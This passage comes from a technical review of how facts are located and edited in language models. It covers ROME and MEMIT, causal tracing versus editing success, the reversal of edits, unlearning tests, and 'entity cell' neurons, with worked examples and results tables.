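
and $W'k = (2, 0)$, as required. The table compares this update with one that ignores $C$ and treats both directions alike.

| Input | Change in output, using $C$ | Change in output, ignoring $C$ |
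|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the new key | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0), the commonly used direction | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1), the less used direction | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Both updates store the new pair, but ROME's disturbs the commonly used direction less. Summed over the old keys, its squared disturbance is 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the other update.

In the example, the edit doesn't change the output for (4, −1), but the output for (1, 0.9) changes by 92% as much as the output for the new key. So after ROME edits the Eiffel Tower's location, the model will still place a neighbouring subject like the Louvre in Paris only if the two subjects' keys differ enough, after allowing for $C$.

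In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) derive the same update without assuming that the matrix is a memory. Of all rank-one changes that give $W'k = v$, it adds the least variance to the layer's output on ordinary inputs. This update would be a sensible way to change any linear layer, so its success doesn't show that $W_{proj}$ stores facts.

### Choosing the key and the value

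To find $k$, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that begin with different random words and end with the subject's name. They average the middle vectors at the last subject token so that $k$ doesn't depend on one context. Using the name alone lowered ROME's overall score on CounterFact from 89.2 to 86.1.

They find $v$ by gradient descent. They replace the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, then adjust $z$ to minimise

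$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt and each $x_j$ is a random opening. The first term is small when the model gives "Rome" a high probability. The second term measures how much the model's predictions change after $p'$, a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is a", and helps preserve the prediction that the Eiffel Tower is a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a complete edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

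The search finds a vector $v$ that makes the rest of the network produce "Rome", and no part of it depends on where the model stored "Paris".

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, editing layer 18. They used three main scores:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edited prompts for which the new object becomes more probable than the true one.
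- **Paraphrase** is the same share for other wordings of the fact.
- **Neighbourhood** is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true object remains more probable than the new one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
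| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neuron edits | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning, which here means training one layer's $W_{proj}$ further on the new fact, also changed the model's answers for many neighbours. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected the neighbours, but whether the model gave the new fact then depended on how the prompt was worded. ROME mostly avoided both problems.

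The scores show only which of two objects is more probable, not by how much. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability was 97.9 percentage points higher than the true object's on the edited prompt, but only 62.7 points higher on paraphrases.

Two other scores are based on longer texts that the edited model writes. Consistency measures how closely their vocabulary matches that of Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property. It rose from 31.9 to 41.9. Fluency, which is lower when a text repeats itself, dropped slightly from 626.6 to 621.9. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's texts with those from the limited form of fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

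Some of the texts suggest that the model can combine an edit with other knowledge. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. Other edits changed more than the intended fact. After Meng and colleagues made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model generated text that described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

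Dai and colleagues' knowledge neuron edits hardly changed the answers. The vector they added may have been too weak, so this failure doesn't show that they edited the wrong neurons. A fairer test of location would use ROME's search to choose the vector.

### Which token and layer work best

Meng and colleagues also repeated the edits at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL, each time taking the key from the chosen token. Edits worked best at the last subject token. At that token, generalization to other wordings peaked at layer 18, close to the peak for MLP outputs in the causal traces. Specificity was also highest in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues take this match as confirmation that causal tracing had located where the model stores facts.

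The token where an edit works best is weak evidence of where the fact is stored, because it would probably be the same wherever the fact was. A GPT model hasn't read the whole name until the name's last token. An edit tied to an earlier token, such as "Space", would also affect other names containing that word, and an edit tied to a token after the name would depend on how the prompt continues.

The layer where an edit works best is more informative about where the fact is stored, but a middle layer is also a convenient place to insert new information. Very early layers may not yet have combined the parts of the subject's name, and after a very late layer, few attention layers remain to carry the new value to the end of the prompt.

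To compare MLP layers with attention, the researchers fine-tuned the attention weights of layer 33, again limiting how much each weight could change. The edited model completed the original prompt with "Rome", but when they asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it called the tower a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome. Meng and colleagues conclude that MLP layers recall the fact and late attention helps choose the words. However, the two edits differed in method as well as location. Limited fine-tuning also generalised poorly in an MLP layer, with a paraphrase score of 48.7, so the method may explain much of the difference.

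### Spreading edits over several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its creators intended it as a tool for studying storage, not as a practical way to update a model. A follow-up method, MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can store thousands of facts at once. It works in two stages:

1. For each fact, it searches for a change to the hidden state at the last subject token that makes the model give the new answer. In GPT-J, it makes this change after layer 8.
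2. It then edits the MLP layers from 3 to 8 in order, so that together they produce the change. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. After each edit, it recalculates the activations, because a change in one layer affects the layers above.

Within a layer, all the new facts share one update:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ holds the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and $C_0$ is a scaled version of ROME's $C$. MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, whereas ROME requires the new outputs to be exact. With the numbers from the worked example and $C_0 = C$, MEMIT would move the output about 56% of the way from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

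After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an overall CounterFact score of 85.8, while ROME, applied to one fact after another, scored 50.3. ROME's efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were all close to 50%, which is what choosing randomly between the two objects would give. Its results had begun to deteriorate at 32 edits.

MEMIT worked better when it edited more of the layers from 3 to 8, and considerably worse when it edited late MLP layers or attention. This fits the hypothesis that the middle MLP layers build up a subject's properties together. But a single fact can be changed by editing one layer or six, so a successful edit can't show how many layers stored the original fact.

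Both methods also change a fact in only one direction. Editing the model's output for prompts about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing both takes two edits. A memory keyed by subject would behave this way, because a prompt about Seattle produces a different key. The next section covers further failures with reversed facts and synonyms. Meng and colleagues say they did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

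### Overruling a fact without removing it

Since ROME chooses $v$ to produce the new answer, an edit can override the old fact without changing the weights that store it. A small network that Makelov and colleagues use to make a related point illustrates this. It copies its input $x$ into hidden units 1 and 3 and leaves unit 2 at zero. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from unit 3. Changing unit 1's output weight from 0 to −1 makes the output zero for every input, although unit 3 and its weight stay the same. The edit works because unit 1 carries information about the input, even though it had no part in producing the original output.

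The same is possible in a transformer's MLP layer. Its middle vector is longer than its output, so $W_{proj}$ maps many directions in that vector to zero, and some of these may distinguish one subject from another. A rank-one edit can map such a direction to a new output.

Makelov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 XL. They looked for single directions in an MLP's middle vector where copying the value from one prompt to another would change the answer, for example from Paris to Rome. They found such directions, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that $W_{proj}$ ignores. Copying the whole middle vector also barely changed the model's preference between the two cities, which suggests that the layer normally did little to distinguish them. They then showed that ROME edits in many middle layers are approximately equivalent to a similar intervention,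 and concluded that ROME can work whether or not the edited layer holds the fact. The layer could still hold a small share of the fact, as it would if many layers contributed.

Other experiments show that the old fact usually remains in the model after an edit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one parts, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest part was nearly parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. They removed the largest parts, without using the original weights or any information about the edit, and checked whether the model gave its original answer again.

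| Model | Original answer returns, largest part removed | Best result, up to 15 parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% |

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, reversed edits with a single mask, a fixed pattern that sets some of the edited matrix's entries to zero. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on new ones. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the mask zeroed 10% of the entries and raised the share of new cases in which the model preferred the original object from 0.2% to 82%. This is about as high as one could expect, since the unedited model prefers the true object in only about 78% of CounterFact records. The mask was the same for every fact, so it can't have supplied the old answers.

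Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. By their account, the edited layer produces such a strong signal that later attention layers focus on it instead of the original fact. GPT-2 XL gave the new objects an average probability of 0.87 after editing with ROME, but had given the original objects only 0.045 before editing.

These reversals show that the old fact survives, but not that it was stored outside the edited matrix. ROME adds a rank-one change to $W$, so removing that change restores $W$ and any facts stored in it. A more direct test would leave the weights unchanged, replace the layer's output at the subject with one that carries no information about the subject, and see whether the model still answers "Paris".

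An edited model can also return to the old answer without further change to its weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put text about the old answer before the prompt. Llama 3 8B, edited with ROME, then gave the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the kind of text. The researchers had kept only cases in which an edited model reverted, so these rates don't apply to edits in general. Disabling certain late attention heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%. These heads might retrieve the old fact from the weights, or they might copy the answer from the added text.

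A good test of storage therefore needs to compare an edit with edits made elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads and optimised an edit to those heads, which worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer. But optimised edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and when they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, 5 of those edits did too. Truthfulness is a much broader behaviour than recalling one city, so the result may not apply to individual facts. ROME's sweep over tokens and layers is a similar comparison for facts, and it favours the middle layers. However, Hase and colleagues found that ROME was almost equally good at producing the new answer to the edited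 prompt in every layer of GPT-J except the last.

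## Why tracing results do not predict where editing works

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found almost no agreement, for single facts, between the layers where causal tracing shows large effects and the layers where editing works well. Averaged over many facts, tracing effects and the success of ROME edits both peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, and Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that both point to where facts are stored. If so, a fact that causal tracing places in layer 18 should be easier to change there than in layer 5.

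### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase et al. (2023) took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the fractional tracing effect with a window of five MLP layers and took the highest value across tokens. They then used ROME to replace each fact's object with a false one, editing one layer at a time at nine depths between the first and the last of GPT-J's 28 layers.

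Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

An edit that raises the new object's probability from 20% to 90% scores 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%.

ROME and MEMIT normally edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so these are layers 3 to 8 in the previous section.) Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside this range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% when it edited layer 6, its default, and above 96% for every other tested layer except the last.

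In layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked very slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers.

### What the regression compares

Hase and colleagues also pooled the edits from all layers and fit three regressions to predict each edit's rewrite score. The first uses only the layer of the edit, so it predicts the average score for that layer. The second uses only the tracing effect in that layer, and the third uses both. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each regression explains.

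| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, then, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points.

Nearly all of the 94.7% must come from the last layer, so it is less impressive than it looks. The regression on layers had a typical error of 0.073. Together with the 94.7%, this implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. The other layers all averaged between 96% and 99%, so only an average close to zero in the last layer could produce that much variation. Edits there should be expected to fail, because nothing that the last MLP layer adds at the subject's name can reach the end of the prompt.

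In the other layers, almost every edit succeeded, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. For the same reason, the correlation of −0.13 isn't good evidence that edits work worse where tracing effects are strong. More importantly, ROME worked almost everywhere, including in layers where tracing had found little effect.

Tracing also predicted editing success poorly on measures with more room to vary, which are a fairer test. On reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, tracing results explained 0.1%, and the two together explained 30.3%. In most layers, tracing results had a somewhat negative relationship with an overall score that also counts effects on neighbouring subjects.

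The best layer to edit also depends on how edits are scored. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then checked whether an edit made those descriptions less probable. Editing later layers was generally better by this measure, the reverse of the trend for most other measures.

### Four other editing tasks

Perhaps tracing fails to predict these edits because adding a false fact has little to do with where the true one is stored. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other tasks, some closer to what tracing does. They tested each task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on the size of the weight changes. The examples in the table use the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

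| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the layer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
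| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

The result for Fact Erasure is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to remove it. But an edit in another layer can pass this test without removing the fact, by adding a vector that lowers the probability of "Spain".

Tracing improved predictions of editing success most in the Fact Forcing task. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five layers, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 points. They attribute the improvement to the noise added to the subject, the only feature unique to this task.

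Tracing results should have some relationship to editing success, because the two procedures are so similar. Tracing copies a clean MLP output into a noised run, while Fact Forcing changes the weights so that the layer itself produces a helpful output in the noised run. If the clean output works well in a layer, at least one good solution is available to the edit. The relationship may still be weak because the edit can use any output that leads to "Spain".

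### Checks on the result

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, with a dataset of ordinary questions, and with a tracing window of ten layers. They also tried tracing effects from the last subject token alone, because ROME edits there. In another version, they set MLP outputs to zero in a clean run instead of restoring clean outputs in a noised run. None of these changes made localization useful for predicting where editing works.

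One possible explanation is that every fact is spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of it. A check of this used the 74 facts, out of 652, whose tracing effect was concentrated, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak layer had at least half of the peak effect. For these facts, the choice of edited layer explained 92.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%.

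Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited to two models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters, and to short English prompts about simple relations.

### Why the two methods disagree

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute, whether earlier or later. This is plausible because ROME's search can find a vector strong enough to outweigh a later layer that still adds "Seattle" to the hidden state.

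They also propose that many layers could store a given fact, and that training happens to use some of them. They have doubts about this, because earlier work found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters. But the proposal could still be right despite that finding, because ROME searches for a new vector that suits the layer it is editing instead of moving one unchanged from another layer.

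Their most general explanation, given in the first section, is that tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, not where best to change it. The claim that a fact can be changed in a component is a fifth claim, separate from the four in that section, and it doesn't imply any of them.

Hase and colleagues show that tracing and editing, which many researchers had treated as measuring the same thing, give different results for individual facts. They describe this as successful editing in layers where the fact is not stored. Their experiments don't quite show that, because they identify the storage layers by tracing, which can't show which weights hold a fact.

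Tracing does predict, on average, which token to edit. It pointed to the last subject token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with this insight but note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. But as argued in the previous section, edits would probably work best at that token wherever the fact was stored.

### Edits that miss reversed facts and synonyms

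A high rewrite score also doesn't mean the model has adopted the new fact. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They also edited the model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia", the medical term.

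They measured this on three ParaRel relations. For the two relations about capitals, they tested the reversed fact. For field of work, they tested whether the model also gave the matching occupation, such as "a linguist" for someone whose field had been edited from philosophy to linguistics.

| Relation | Follow-up test | GPT-2 XL: edited prompt | GPT-2 XL: follow-up | Llama 2 7B: edited prompt | Llama 2 7B: follow-up |
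|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of | Reversed fact | 96.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Capital | Reversed fact | 99.8% | 25.2% | 100% | 33.6% |
| Field of work | Occupation | 99.8% | 52.4% | 100% | 58.4% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME changes only associations between particular tokens. They found that edits to grammar were just as narrow. After an edit made the model write "The authors near the taxi drivers is", the model still used a plural verb after "The pilots".

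Failure on the reversed facts is weak evidence against storage, because a memory keyed by subject would fail the same test, as the previous section explained. The model also keeps its old fact about Rome and Italy, which the edit wasn't designed to remove. The grammar example has a similar explanation, because ROME tied that edit to the subject "the authors".

The toothache example is more of a problem for the idea that ROME finds and replaces the stored fact. If the model stored one entry for this complaint and used it for every synonym, replacing that entry would also have changed the answer for "tooth pain". Either the model has separate entries for the synonyms, or ROME overrode the answer for one word and left a shared entry unchanged.

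The occupation test examines what the edited layer writes into the hidden state. If it wrote something like "works in linguistics", later layers should be able to turn that into either "linguistics" or "linguist". They did so only a little more than half the time. But ROME had searched for a vector that produces the word "linguistics", so the vector may be much more closely tied to one word than what the layer normally writes. Measuring how often the unedited model gives both the field and the occupation correctly would help show how it stores its original facts.

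These failures are therefore evidence that MLP weights do not store facts in a form that supports inference, at least for facts that ROME inserted. The weights may still store simpler associations that work only in one direction and for one name.

### Choosing layers in newer models

Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, traces base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, then edits the block of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the tracing peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This training probably didn't move the facts, so the shift is another reason to doubt that a tracing peak shows where facts are stored.

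*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work found the same weak relationship between tracing results and editing success in additional models. It uses the gradients for the old and new answers, rather than tracing, to choose which layers to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-ranked words in layers 2 and 3 for prompts whose traces pointed to much later layers.

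The benefit of choosing layers more carefully varies. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edits a model that handles both images and text. Editing the last three layers gave a reliability of 94.8%, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. The differences were larger on a finer test of generalization, where the scores were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3%, respectively.

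*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that tracing can predict where editing works. Masked diffusion models start with masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, ranking the layers by tracing effect gave almost the same order as ranking them by editing success, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

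The study of diffusion models compares whole layers, as Meng and colleagues did, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing helps to choose a layer for a particular fact. The findings can both be true, because the same few layers may be the best place to edit almost any fact. Edits to Dream also succeed across a wide range of layers, as they do in GPT-J.

The same study found that tracing results had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with results from gradient attribution and from switching MLP layers off. So localization methods can give similar results and still fail to predict where editing works.

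### Comparing with random locations

To support a claim about location, editing should work better at the proposed location than elsewhere. Wang and Veitch show that this comparison can mislead. To make a model more truthful, they first used a simple edit, adding the average difference between a head's activations for truthful and untruthful answers. With this edit, the 16 heads chosen by probes did far better than random heads, many of which had no noticeable effect. But when they optimised the edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones.

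The simple edit probably favoured the chosen heads because the same activations determined both which heads were chosen and what the edit was. The comparison between knowledge neurons and random neurons in BERT has a related weakness, since its edits weren't optimised either.

Wang and Veitch argue that a strong claim of localization requires a location to be unique, or at least necessary. None of the five single heads that worked as well as full fine-tuning had stood out in the probes. The heads chosen using the probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only scores fixed answers, so they may still have some special role.

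### Removing facts from known locations

Unlearning aims to remove particular information from a trained model. It should test storage better than inserting a new fact does, because removal should depend on where the information is, as long as the test can distinguish removal from suppression. For this reason, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that researchers should check a model's parameters as well as its answers.

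The evidence on whether localization helps is mixed. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that restricting changes to selected parameters leads to effective removal, and it did not hold in their controlled experiments. But in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that results differed starkly with the method used to choose the components. They compared causal tracing with choosing the MLP layers thought to look up the fact at the subject. They expected the lookup layers to be the better target, because if the fact still enters the hidden state, a different prompt might extract it another way.

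All of these studies face the problem that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Testing one attribution method against another would only measure how well the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

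They then used existing methods to remove the details of people in three of the groups, and checked whether the changes fell on the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the answers well. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, did no better. A simple method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

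To test whether the details were really gone, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the models on data about other people, then asked for the removed details again, up to 200 times per person. The models produced the fewest email addresses after removal with the method that used the known location. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO prevented recovery just as well.

This is the most direct evidence so far that editing the weights that hold a fact can have a different effect from suppressing the answer elsewhere. It also shows that a method can stop a model from giving an answer while mostly changing weights that don't hold the fact. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the method that was given the location also used a different training objective from SimNPO. A better control would apply the same objective to a random set of weights of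 the same size.

The setup also differs from ordinary training because it scatters the chosen weights at random through nearly all layers. Methods that select whole layers, such as AlphaEdit, therefore had little chance of matching them. Ordinary training might group related facts together, or it might spread each one even more widely.

A fact may be hard to remove for reasons other than its location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the training data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, models with less entangled internal representations could forget the target information with less damage to the rest. Even if the weights behind a fact are correctly identified, editing them could still damage other facts that depend on them.

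## Neurons that respond to one person or place

Most of the experiments so far looked for the parts of a model involved in recalling a single fact, such as the Space Needle's location. A model might also have neurons for the Space Needle itself, which would affect its answers to every question about the tower. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (April 2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched for such neurons and called them entity cells. The idea comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person.

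While Dai and colleagues had used different wordings of the same fact, Yona and colleagues used prompts about different aspects of the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They studied 200 popular entities from PopQA in seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The entities were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organizations and 64 others, mostly films and television series.

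### Strong and steady activation

The search uses each neuron's activation at the last token of the entity's name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so Yona and colleagues subtracted the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. The result, $z$, measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the stability score over several prompts about one entity is

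$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Suppose three prompts about Barack Obama give one neuron $z$ values of 9, 10 and 11, and another neuron 4, 12 and 20. The first has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so it scores about 122. The second has a higher mean, 12, but a standard deviation of 6.5, so it scores only 22. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

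Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes for their templates but report using only two prompts per entity. This makes the score unreliable, because two values can be nearly equal by chance and produce a very high score. Values of 5.00 and 5.02 give a score of 2,510, while the larger values 20 and 24 give 242.

The score also doesn't measure how the neuron responds to other entities. A neuron that was active for every name could get a high score, because the generic prompts are fragments that don't end with a name, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". But most of the 200 entities had different top neurons.

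In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. If the top neurons were spread evenly over the model's 28 layers, about 21% would be in those layers. Yona and colleagues point out that the search covered every layer, so nothing in it forced this result. But the score may favour early layers. In those layers, the hidden state at the name contains less information from the preceding words, so activations probably vary less between prompts, which makes the score's denominator smaller.

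### Suppressing and activating one neuron

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B depends on these neurons, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by factors stepping down from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model retained facts about the entity, using its performance with unfamiliar names as a baseline. Multiplying the activation of Obama's neuron by −3 reduced retention from 1.0 to 0.123 for Obama but only to 0.996 for Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind, with a substantial loss for the matching entity and no general breakdown.

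The 69 failures show that strong, steady activation isn't enough to identify a neuron the model depends on. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026) reports a similar problem for network records, such as a hostname's IP address. Ranking neurons by correlation identified the same neuron as intervening on them in only one of five models.

In a second experiment, Yona and colleagues tested whether activating a single neuron could make the model recall facts about an entity the question didn't name. They replaced the name in each question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the internal vector at "X" to an average over entities, then moved the neuron's activation towards its value for the missing entity. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

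The test used 109 questions that the model had answered correctly with the real name. Activating the entity's own neuron recovered 69 of the answers (63.3%). The average vector alone recovered 1.8%, as did activating another entity's neuron. A single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using the five highest-ranked neurons raised this only to 42.

One neuron ranked first for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" in several scripts.

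### Testing the claim

Scaling a neuron's activation by −3 changes the hidden state four times as much as silencing the neuron does. If the neuron normally adds $a\,v$ to the hidden state, silencing it removes $a\,v$, while scaling by −3 makes it add $-3a\,v$, which pushes the hidden state in the direction opposite to its usual effect. The model might work well without the neuron and still fail when the activation is scaled by −3, so the result at −3 doesn't show that the neuron is necessary.

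The control entity is also an easy test, because Obama's neuron is probably almost inactive on prompts about Trump, and multiplying a value near zero by −3 leaves it near zero. The 0.996 therefore shows that the neuron is selective, but not that it matters more for Obama than other neurons that respond to his name. Applying the same scaling to one of those neurons would test this.

The setup of the activation experiment also makes success easier. The starting vector already represents a typical entity, so the neuron only has to specify which one. The researchers also tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from the average, and kept the best one for each entity. This choice can't explain the whole result. If each strength had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed about 15% of the time, far below 63.3%. But a neuron activated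 at many times its usual strength may do more than it does in an ordinary run.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence about the weights than a successful ROME edit. ROME searches for a vector that produces the desired answer, whereas this vector comes from the neuron's output weights, which were set during training. Those weights must therefore contain something that later layers treat as Obama.

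It is less clear whether the neurons respond to entities or to words. Qwen2.5-7B has the same top neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. These neurons seem to respond to the last word of the name. The neurons for *Cars* and *Up* passed the suppression test, but a prompt like "The origin of Up" hardly identifies a film. On the other hand, Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, and "FBI" shares no word with "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The list probably includes both kinds of neuron.

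### Access to facts held elsewhere

A neuron can be necessary for recalling every fact about Obama without storing any of them. Its output weights form one fixed vector, which it adds to the residual stream whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace. That vector could encode several facts at once, or it might only identify Obama, with later layers using it to look up the facts.

In the toy network from the first section, neuron A links a direction $s$, which represents the Space Needle, to the code for Seattle. An earlier neuron, E, could recognise the tower's name and write $s$. Silencing E would then remove the answer "Seattle", along with the tower's architect and height if other neurons use $s$ to find them. Activating E at a placeholder would bring all of these back. But the weights that connect the tower to its city would still be in A.

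Yona and colleagues favour a similar account, in which entity cells give access to facts distributed across other parts of the model. The neurons' position in layers 0 to 5 fits this, because earlier studies found that later MLP layers add more attributes at the subject's last token. Freezing the later MLP outputs at "X" while activating Obama's neuron would help to show whether the neuron gives access to facts stored elsewhere or carries them itself. If the model still produced his wife's name, the neuron's own vector would probably carry that fact.

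Entity cells also show that some of the relevant neurons are not tied to a particular wording, although query localization might suggest that they all are. The two ideas are compatible if early neurons identify the subject and later ones depend on the question.

### Weaker effects in other models

The causal evidence comes mainly from Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many of the 200 top neurons passed the suppression test in five models, and how many of those also passed an activation test. To pass the activation test, a neuron had to restore at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and do clearly better than both controls.

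| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were generally deeper and spread across more layers. The same neuron ranked first for different forms of a name only 30% to 50% of the time. Suppressing neurons in OLMo also affected the control entity. Like Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B had its top neurons in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects.

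The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. This shows that the neurons survive further training, but it isn't an independent replication, because the tuned model began as a copy of the original.

The choice of entities also limits the claim. Even among these 200, the more popular entities were more likely to have reliable neurons. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, far fewer than the number of people, places and works in its training text, so most entities can't have a dedicated neuron.

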